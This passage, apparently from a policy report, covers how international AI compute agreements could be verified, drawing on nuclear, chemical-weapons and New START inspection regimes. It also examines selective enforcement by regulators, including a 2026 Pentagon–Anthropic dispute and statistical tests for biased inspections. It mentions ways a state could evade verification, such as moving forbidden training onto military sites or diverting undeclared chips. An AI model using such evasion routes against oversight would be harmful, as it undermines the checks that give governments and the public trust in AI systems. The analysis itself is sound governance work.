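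Both arguments are sound, but they concern different purposes. If the US wants to stay ahead of a rival, one-sided checks are a reasonable tool, and it makes no sense to complain that they are one-sided. If it wants to prevent accidents with powerful models, a company's nationality is a poor guide to which companies to check. A government that cites safety to justify a rule designed to keep it ahead of a rival will find it harder to persuade anyone to join a shared inspection regime later.

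One-sided checks can also end up covering fewer chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the American chips they are still allowed to buy because they are building their own supply. US export rules will be much less useful for tracking that supply. Baker and colleagues suggest that the US might instead export more chips if it could verify how buyers use them, which would spare harmless users a ban on their whole country.

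### What four older regimes show

Governments have inspected one another's weapons and industries for decades, under rules with very different degrees of evenness.

| Regime | Who is open to inspection | Amount of inspection | Who chooses the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | All nuclear material in most countries, but only volunteered sites in five | 189 states in 2023 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
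| Chemical Weapons Convention | Relevant chemical plants in all 193 member states | 241 industry inspections in a normal year | The treaty's own inspectorate, partly by weighted lottery |
| New START | US and Russian strategic nuclear forces | 18 a year on each side | The inspecting side |
| US audit inspections in China | Firms that audit companies listed in the US | 8 audits at 2 firms in 2022 | The US audit regulator |

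**Nuclear safeguards** are uneven by design. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China do not have to. Each of the five has offered the IAEA a list of civilian sites, and the agency inspects only a few of them. In 1967 President Johnson promised to open American civilian plants, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would handicap only their own industries. Inspecting American plants does little to prevent the spread of weapons, but it addressed this complaint at low cost.

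Most countries have complied anyway. They got access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance about their neighbours, and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. But India has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory, and North Korea left in 2003. The inspections were also seriously flawed, because for many years the agency mostly checked material that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit other places, though signing it is voluntary.

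The International Atomic Energy Agency used a fixed formula that based inspections on the amount of nuclear material in a country, so much of its effort went to countries such as Japan, Canada and Germany, which had large nuclear industries but drew little suspicion. When it began to consider each country as a whole, Russia objected that the agency's new discretion could become political.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. Among the least dangerous plants, the inspectorate chooses sites at random, with odds weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. For these and the next category up, the treaty also limits the yearly inspections in any one country to three plus 5% of its plants, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants could get four inspections, or one for every five plants, while a country with 1,000 could get 20, or one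 for every 50. The cap protects large countries from too many inspections, but it means that small industries can get much closer scrutiny.

By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons have been harder to eliminate. The treaty's investigators concluded that Syria's air force used chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. The United States has also weakened the treaty's equal treatment of members with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

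**New START** is the closest of the four to strict equality. The US and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. They carried out 328 inspections in total, and the US generally judged that Russia kept within the limits. Equal quotas made sense because the two forces were about the same size.

Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It argued that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace after its invasion of Ukraine kept its inspectors from reaching American bases, while American inspectors could still reach Russian ones. The US disputed this. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The war was surely the main reason inspections never resumed, but a treaty that allows each side 18 visits should also guarantee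 the visas and flights they require.

For more than a decade, China did not let the American audit regulator fully inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress gave the regulator leverage by passing a law to ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. The law applied to every country, but China was the main one that hadn't agreed to full inspections, and about 200 Chinese companies risked losing their listings.

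In August 2022 the United States and China signed an agreement that let American inspectors choose any firm and any audit, see the complete working papers, and interview staff with Chinese officials taking part. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. China's regulator describes the agreement as binding both sides equally, though an American threat led to it. The agreement is an encouraging precedent for audits of companies that want access to a foreign market, but it would not help with auditing a military data centre that sells nothing abroad.

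### Proposals for an AI agreement

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement focus on the US and China. Scher and Thiergart would begin with international inspectors, who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, concludes that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology.

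Baker and colleagues say inspectors must establish both that declared computing has been described accurately and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared. They propose six largely independent ways of checking: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. With several methods available, neither government has to rely entirely on a device that the other might have tampered with.

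The methods that rely on people would work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in a country with a free press can report a secret project more safely than one in a country where the government controls the courts. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, though a government that wanted to cheat seems unlikely to adopt them. National intelligence favours whichever side has better satellites and spies. The technical methods should work more evenly across countries once they are ready.

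Re-running part of a rival's training job while protecting its secrets takes a computing cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart admit is "a tall order". They also describe a cruder check that doesn't require reading any code. Chips would be arranged in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run a finished text model for users, but it could not efficiently join a huge training run. An inspector would have to check the cables and keep watch on them.

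*Military sites.* A check of the cabling might suit a military data centre, where no government will let a foreigner see the work. Another model is the chemical treaty, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment, restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, and log off its computers during a visit. Logging off the computers would defeat a compute-use audit, so an AI treaty would need its own list of permitted protections. If it exempted military sites, either side could move a forbidden project onto a base.

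To find undeclared sites, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings, because few factories make advanced chips and a training run can be spread over many small data centres. If a country received a million chips and declared 900,000, inspectors would ask about the rest. Tracking is also easier if fewer countries have the chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help with that. Export controls could therefore make a later agreement easier to verify, even though they make a rival distrustful.

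Some verification tools could also be used against other countries. Checks under the Chip Security Act would only reveal where a chip is. But Infobae reports that Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected. Whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such step.

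### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to any inspections. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls it the "AI Dialogue".

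United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks in September and that the next would take place on 27 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful groundwork, since neither side can recognise the other's evaluations until it knows how they are done.

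As of mid-November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The China analyst Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. The reporting laws matter because a government can't warn the other about an accident that its own developers haven't disclosed.

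In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The new US rule on renting chips took effect the day before Bessent described this agreement on television. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

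### Sharing the inspections

Countries that do want to audit across borders could divide the work in several ways.

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's audits. The US and the EU do this for drug factories, and American officials assessed each EU member's inspectorate before agreeing to rely on its reports. A similar agreement for AI would spare Tarrant its overlapping audits. But the audits have to measure the same thing. If Canada left synthetic data out of a model's training compute and the EU included it, the EU could not use Canada's figure. Developers might also move to whichever member country had the most lenient auditors. Mutual recognition suits allies, but it is hard to imagine the US accepting a Chinese certificate for a Chinese data centre.

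Joint teams need less trust, because inspectors from both sides see the same evidence at the same time. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a shared agency in 1991 that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. If both sides have to approve a joint team's report, the host's inspectors can block any criticism of their own country, so each side should be able to file its own findings. A joint team also lets a rival's engineers into the building, and some of them might come away with confidential information.

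Under a reciprocal quota, each side inspects the other a fixed number of times a year. New START, for example, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each. Legislators can understand a rule like this, and neither side looks subordinate. Two rival powers could adopt the same quota for compute-use audits, but AI compute is not divided as evenly as American and Russian warheads were.

| | Larger power | Smaller power |
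|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Data centres | 200 | 40 |
| Inspections it must accept each year | 18 | 18 |
| Chance that a given data centre is inspected | 9% | 45% |
| Inspections per million chips | 2.25 | 22.5 |

If each side trained a forbidden model in one declared data centre, and inspecting that centre had an 80% chance of exposing it, inspectors would catch the smaller power 36% of the time and the larger one 7%. The smaller power would face ten times as much scrutiny per chip, although it has far less capacity to break the agreement.

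The larger power would have to accept 90 visits a year to give every data centre the same 45% chance of inspection, or 180 to equalise visits per chip. Its legislators would notice that foreign inspectors came five or ten times as often as their own went abroad. The chemical treaty's formula would give 13 visits to the larger power and five to the smaller, which narrows the gap in visits per site to about two to one but leaves both with few visits.

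A better compromise might be to keep the number of visits equal and scale the number of remote checks with each side's chip count. Suppose the forbidden training run would use 20,000 chips, and both sides keep trustworthy records of what each chip does. That is 0.25% of the larger power's chips and 2.5% of the smaller one's. For a 95% chance of finding the run, inspectors would need about 1,200 random checks of the larger power's records but only about 120 of the smaller power's. Both sides would then face the same risk of being caught for the same violation. Each would still host 18 visits, which inspectors could use to confirm that the inventories behind the records were complete.

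This depends on the technical methods that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished, and on agreement about which total each chip counts toward. Tarrant's data centre is in Malaysia, but its owner is American and its user is Canadian. Counting it by location is simplest, but then either power could move a project to a country that hadn't joined. If the treaty counted it by owner, the US would be promising access to a building in Malaysia, and Malaysia would have to agree.

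## Detecting and preventing selective enforcement

Enforcement becomes selective when officials use their decisions to help or hurt a company for reasons unrelated to the rule. This can happen even when a regulator sets sensible thresholds, counts everyone's compute the same way and distributes inspections fairly, because officials also decide when an audit begins, who gets an exception and who hears about the findings.

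### How officials can bend an even rule

Each form of selective enforcement has an innocent version that looks much the same from outside.

| Form | How an official could use it | Innocent version | Evidence that helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Inspect a company because it criticised the government or competes with a favoured firm | The company had the highest risk score | Other companies' scores |
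| Fitting a threshold | Draw the line just below one company's figure | Models become dangerous at about that level | Whether officials knew the figure before they chose the line |
| Granting waivers | Excuse a favoured firm from part of the count | The firm's situation is unusual | Whether its rivals could apply for the same waiver |
| Timing an audit | Open an audit just before a release and keep it open | The new model is the one that needs checking | How long similar audits took |
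| Leaking findings | Give a reporter one company's bad results | An employee thought the public should know | Who had access, and whether rivals' results leak too |

An audit that delays a model's release can cost the developer more than a fine would. If a new model would bring its developer $100 million a month, a two-month delay costs $200 million, while the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois is $3 million. An official can cause that delay without ever proving a violation, and can end the audit with a clean report.

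A regulator with 12 inspections for 30 developers has to choose among them, so selection is not unfair in itself. A priority is easiest to defend if the regulator announces it before knowing whom it will affect, can connect it to the purpose of the rule, and applies it to everyone in the same position. The European Commission's plan to send more requests to companies outside its Code of Practice partly meets this standard. Any provider can sign the code, and signatories have already promised to document some of what the Commission wants to know. But it was clear that the plan would affect Meta, and the Commission can learn little from a signature about how a company counts compute.

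Settlements can hide favouritism as easily as waivers. Christoph explains that a provider under investigation for systemic risk can offer commitments. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it need take no further action. This may fix a problem much sooner than years of litigation would. But two providers with the same problem could get very different terms, and outsiders could compare them only if the Commission published both.

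### Whether compute limits resist political misuse

The AI Futures Project argues that some rules are much harder for a government to misuse than others. It proposes compute limits that set minimum shares for outside customers and published safety research. It claims that these limits would apply equally to all frontier companies and that a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked.

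In the long run, the group prefers a different regime, in which outside assessors would estimate the risk of catastrophe from each company's work and the government would limit that risk to, for example, 1% a month. The group accepts that this regime is more open to malice, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased.

Whether a company passes a risk limit can depend on how officials weight the assessors' estimates. Suppose the limit is 1% a month, and one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.8% while another puts it at 1.3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.05%, and the company fails. If the first assessor's estimate gets 70% of the weight, the average is 0.95%, and the company passes. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which helps, but an official who sees the estimates before fixing the weights could still choose them to suit one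 company.

The claim about compute limits is too strong, though, and the rest of the proposal gives officials several ways to favour a company. For example, a government that knew how much of its compute each company used for customers could pick a minimum that its favourite already met and that another company could meet only by closing most of its research. The AI Futures Project also wants the government to adjust the minimums as it measures AI capabilities, so officials would have repeated chances to do this.

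Officials could also enforce a rule selectively through how they count compute use. Suppose a company must use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers, and it uses 60% for paying customers and 15% for free users. It complies only if free users count as outside customers. Both readings are reasonable, so an official could choose whichever one hurts a company they want to target.

Under the proposal, companies could also get waivers from the duty to publish their safety research. A favoured company could then keep a valuable advance secret while its rival had to publish a similar one. The choice of whom to inspect also matters, because a limit has little effect on a company whose job records nobody checks.

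The AI Futures Project concedes that a company could bribe officials to overlook a violation, but argues that such corruption is easier to catch because a compute violation is more clear-cut. An official who favours a company under a compute limit has to accept a false figure, approve an exception or skip an inspection. A second auditor with the records can find any of these, whereas a biased estimate of catastrophic risk may leave no such trace.

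### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned a military contract, not an audit, but it left an unusually detailed public record of how officials can act against an AI developer. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

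The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out an undisputed timeline. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, President Trump called it a radical left company and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

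The dispute is about the government's motive. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She relied partly on officials' own statements tying the punishment to the company's rhetoric and ideology. The four-page memo justifying the designation was dated one business day after Hegseth ordered it. Its author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract, and two days after the memo he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". The government had also dropped its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems.

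The government argued that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. It had acted only after the refusal, and it said that if it had wanted to punish speech, it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. A military buyer has good reason to worry about software that might not perform a task the buyer considers lawful. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but the government had gone much further by cutting Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

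A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voting 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding, written for the majority, that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerned what Anthropic did, not why.

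The two laws' different wording explains much of this. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. case covers "any person" who might disrupt or manipulate a system. The D.C. majority said it did not dispute the California court's conclusions, but it rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the exclusion resulted from the refused contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

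Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

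The government imposed these measures and one court found them retaliatory, but whether the surviving designation was also retaliation is still in dispute. The case supports the AI Futures Project's worry about subjective assessments, because the government's argument came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic. Officials could also choose between two laws, one of which was much easier to satisfy. An audit regime with several overlapping legal bases would have the same weakness.

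### The FTC inquiry and complaints about the EU

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. There is no public evidence that the FTC picked its targets for political reasons, and investigating several competitors at once is what one would expect from a fair regulator. But the FTC could still be selective when it decides whom to sue. Presidents appoint its commissioners, and this president had attacked one of the companies by name, so outsiders have good reason to compare the outcomes for each company.

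The inquiry, though not a compute-use audit, bears on the White House Accord, which the FTC may end up enforcing. The Cato Institute asks whether a company that passes its external audit would be safe from legal action, and whether the government could impose other sanctions while an FTC case was pending. The Accord leaves both questions open.

US officials make the opposite complaint about Europe. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes and fines against American service companies. It named European companies that might face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral. The European Commission says its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

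Each side has some evidence. Five of the first six companies designated under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, were American. Andreas Schwab, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on that law, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that it should focus on the biggest companies and not add a European one just to please President Biden. On the other hand, the EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Zalando, a German retailer, came under those duties and lost a court challenge to them in 2025. Christoph's list of early proceedings under that Act includes TikTok and AliExpress, which have Chinese parents, as well as X and Meta.

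The EU's platform rules fall heavily on American companies, but it is only alleged that the EU acts because they are American. A rule for the largest platforms would fall heavily on them regardless of intent. Schwab's remark is evidence about one legislator's aims, and he may have thought the largest companies were the biggest problem. The dispute is also mostly about platforms, not AI audits. The closest AI example is the Commission's follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Both are American, but if half of 30 companies were American, two chosen at random would both be American 24% of the time. Both had also disclosed serious incidents, which could explain the follow-up.

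### What a company would have to prove

American law makes selective enforcement very hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants facing crack-cocaine charges argued that federal prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. The defendant was Black in all 24 similar cases that the local public defender's office closed in 1991. The defendants asked for the prosecutors' files to prove the rest of their claim. The Supreme Court refused because the defendants had not shown that prosecutors had spared people of other races who could have been charged.

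A defendant has to prove that the policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials had a discriminatory purpose. Under *Armstrong*, a defendant needs some evidence of both even to see the government's files. An AI developer's best evidence of unequal treatment would be the regulator's records on its competitors, but the developer would first need evidence about those competitors to obtain the records. *Armstrong* concerned criminal charges, and a challenge to an AI audit would usually be a civil case under somewhat different rules, but the developer would face the same practical problem.

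Proving a discriminatory purpose takes more than showing that officials knew a policy would affect critics most. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government prosecuted only those men who reported their own failure to register for the draft or whom others reported. Many were vocal protesters, but the Supreme Court upheld the policy because nobody had shown that the government chose them for protesting. A regulator that investigated only the AI companies that disclosed incidents could make a similar defence.

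The Supreme Court has also let an agency act against one company first. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car-parts supplier asked the courts to delay an order against it until the FTC had acted against its competitors. The Court let the FTC decide whether to delay.

Some selective enforcement claims succeed, as in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), where San Francisco had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while approving nearly all of the roughly 80 others. With only a few dozen AI developers to audit, such a clear pattern could take many years to appear.

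A retaliation claim was more promising for Anthropic because it did not require finding a similar company that the government had spared. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The burden then moved to the government to show that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

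The officials had helped Anthropic's case by posting their anger online. A careful official who opened an audit out of the same anger would write only about risk. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* also reports the government's argument that courts owe officials the most deference when they predict threats to national security. An AI regulator could make much the same argument about catastrophic risk.

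Going to court also takes time. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military technology during an active conflict. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller developer might fail before it could win its case.

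EU law has a broader principle of equal treatment, under which the EU may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions-trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals or aluminium. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable, but accepted the EU's reasons for starting with steel. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, and including them would have made the new scheme much harder to run. Limited administrative capacity can therefore justify different treatment if the institution can explain why the difference is needed.

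A company that has broken the rules gains little by pointing to a competitor that escaped punishment, because EU courts generally hold that nobody can rely on an unlawful favour to someone else. Comparisons are more useful when the Commission fines several companies in one decision, as it does with cartels, because the courts can then compare the fines and reduce one that is too high relative to the others. A company can also allege misuse of powers, but it needs objective and consistent evidence that officials acted mainly for an improper purpose.

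### Measuring bias in inspections

Because intent is hard to prove, an oversight body should track patterns across all developers instead of waiting for one to sue. It can start by comparing inspection rates among similar firms.

Suppose that 10 of 30 developers are foreign and the regulator says it chooses which ones to audit at random. If it chooses two, the probability that both are foreign is 10/30 × 9/29, or about 10%, so this result would be weak evidence of bias. If it chooses six, the probability that all are foreign is about 0.04%, and the regulator would need to explain such a result. The probability that at least five of the six are foreign is still less than 1%.

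Milder bias takes longer to detect. Suppose the regulator inspects 12 developers a year and inspects foreign ones at twice the domestic rate, so that six of the 12 are foreign. A fair draw would produce at least six foreign developers about 12% of the time in a single year, but at least 18 over three years only about 0.7% of the time. The oversight body should therefore combine results from several years.

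These figures only show whether the draw was random, and a regulator that selects by risk does not claim that it is. Suppose it draws its six developers at random from the nine with more than 50,000 chips, eight of which are foreign. The chance that all six are foreign is then 33%, so that result would not look suspicious. The oversight body should still ask who chose the 50,000-chip threshold and whether they knew which companies would be above it.

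Anyone checking for selective enforcement should decide in advance which comparisons to make. Even if enforcement is fair, someone who checks ten unrelated characteristics, such as nationality, age and political donations, has a 65% chance of finding at least one pattern that would occur only 10% of the time by chance.

### Why the rate of violations can mislead

Another common test compares how often inspections find violations in different groups of developers. If inspectors find violations at 50% of the domestic developers they visit but only 35% of the foreign ones, they seem to be inspecting foreign developers on weaker evidence. Economists have long known that this test has a flaw, called infra-marginality. The test uses the average rate across all the developers inspected in each group, but bias shows up in the borderline cases.

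The table shows two invented regulators that each inspect four domestic and four foreign developers. The first inspects any developer with at least a 20% chance of a violation. The second uses the same standard for foreign developers but inspects domestic ones only if that chance is at least 40%.

| Regulator | Chance of a violation at each domestic developer inspected | Domestic average | Chance at each foreign developer inspected | Foreign average |
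|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20%, 20%, 80%, 80% | 50% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 80% | 35% |
| Biased | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 20%, 20%, 60%, 60% | 40% |

The test wrongly flags the fair regulator and misses the biased one. The bias could be visible in the regulator's records if they included risk scores for developers it did not inspect, since they would show that it passed over a domestic developer at 30% but inspected a foreign one at 20%. Random inspections also help, because they measure how common violations are in each group without relying on the regulator's suspicions. With so few developers, though, they would take years to give a useful answer.

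Inspectors can also bias audit results by searching harder at some companies than at others. They will usually find more violations in twenty days at one developer than in five days at another, so the oversight body should record inspection time alongside the violations.

Penalties need a similar comparison. Suppose two developers each leave 10²⁵ FLOP out of their filings, and one pays 60% of the maximum fine while the other pays 10%. The difference may be fair if the second reported its own mistake and the first hid its omission for two years. The comparison has to include developers that received a warning, a settlement or no penalty, because data on fines alone would leave out the most favoured companies.

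### The US tax audits

Inspection rates can be very uneven even if officials don't know who belongs to which group. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask for taxpayers' race or use it to choose audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) estimated race from names and neighbourhoods in about 148 million tax returns, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range reflects the uncertainty in the race estimates.

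Much of the difference came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing which of these taxpayers to audit. Choosing the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Some other goals tended to raise those rates, such as minimising the share of audits that found nothing to correct, or looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. The IRS commissioner told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings also suggested a disparity.

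In AI audits, an apparently neutral performance goal can determine who gets inspected. Inspectors rewarded for the share of visits that find a violation have reason to visit small developers with poor paperwork, while those rewarded for the amount of undeclared compute they find have more reason to visit the largest developers. Before adopting a goal, the regulator should use past data to check which companies inspectors would visit under it.

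The study could detect the disparity because it had data from millions of tax returns, and it did not need to show that anyone at the IRS intended the disparity. An AI regulator will have far less data. A company suing under *Armstrong* would also need evidence of intent, so it could lose in court even if a similar disparity justified changing the rule for selecting audits.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

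None of the usual safeguards deals with every form of selective enforcement.

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | What it costs | How officials could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a reason after choosing a target | Developers can plan around the criteria | Write criteria that fit one company |
| Selection logs | Hiding who else was eligible | Record-keeping and secure storage | Leave a company off the list |
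| Written reasons | Unexplained exceptions, waivers and delays | Staff time and slower decisions | Use the same vague paragraph each time |
| Appeal | Letting a bad decision stand | Delay, and legal fees that large firms can afford more easily | Act first, so the harm is done before the hearing |
| Separating auditor and enforcer | Shaping findings to support a punishment | Two teams, and some lost knowledge | Appoint allies to both |
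| Fixed penalties | Punishing a disfavoured company more heavily | Less room to reflect intent or cooperation | Classify the violation differently |

The Anthropic case happened to test three of these safeguards. The law that the California court considered requires officials to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain the alternatives to Congress. Hegseth stated that no such measure was available, but neither his decision nor his letters to Congress discussed any alternatives. Officials needed almost no time to write that vague sentence, and it stood until Anthropic went to court. Written reasons are therefore useful only if someone outside the agency can reject inadequate ones.

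The department's rules also separated risk assessment from dealmaking by assigning the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation, but Lin found nobody had changed the rule. In an AI regulator, the team that negotiates with a developer or decides its penalty should not write the audit findings. This separation may slow down simple cases, but the two teams can share records and still make their decisions separately.

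Anthropic also had a right to appeal within 30 days, but the designation took effect immediately. An appeal protects a company much better if it comes before the harm. Appeals should not automatically suspend inspections, because a dishonest developer could use the time to delete its logs. A regulator could inspect at once but delay penalties, publication and bans on release until after a quick hearing. If officials believed waiting was too dangerous, they could act immediately and justify the emergency to a judge within days.

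Fixed penalties are harder to get right. The EU's AI Act lets officials choose any fine up to a maximum for refusing information or access. A fixed fine would punish carelessness and deliberate lying equally. A better rule might set a starting percentage for each type of violation and let officials raise or lower it by up to a quarter if they give written reasons.

The law needs more specific safeguards against audits timed to delay a release and against leaks of confidential reports. It could give each audit a deadline, after which the developer may release its model unless a judge extends the hold. The clock should stop while the developer is late with its records, because otherwise the developer could stall until the deadline passed. To deter leaks, the regulator could log everyone who opens a confidential report and have an outside investigator look into any disclosure. These measures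 might also frighten employees who have a good reason to speak to the press, so the law should protect reports to a designated watchdog.

All of these rules bind an agency, but the measures against Anthropic began with a social-media post by the president, so no selection log would have stopped them. A regulator whose head the president can't easily dismiss would be harder to use against one company, but also harder for voters to hold to account if it ran the audits badly.
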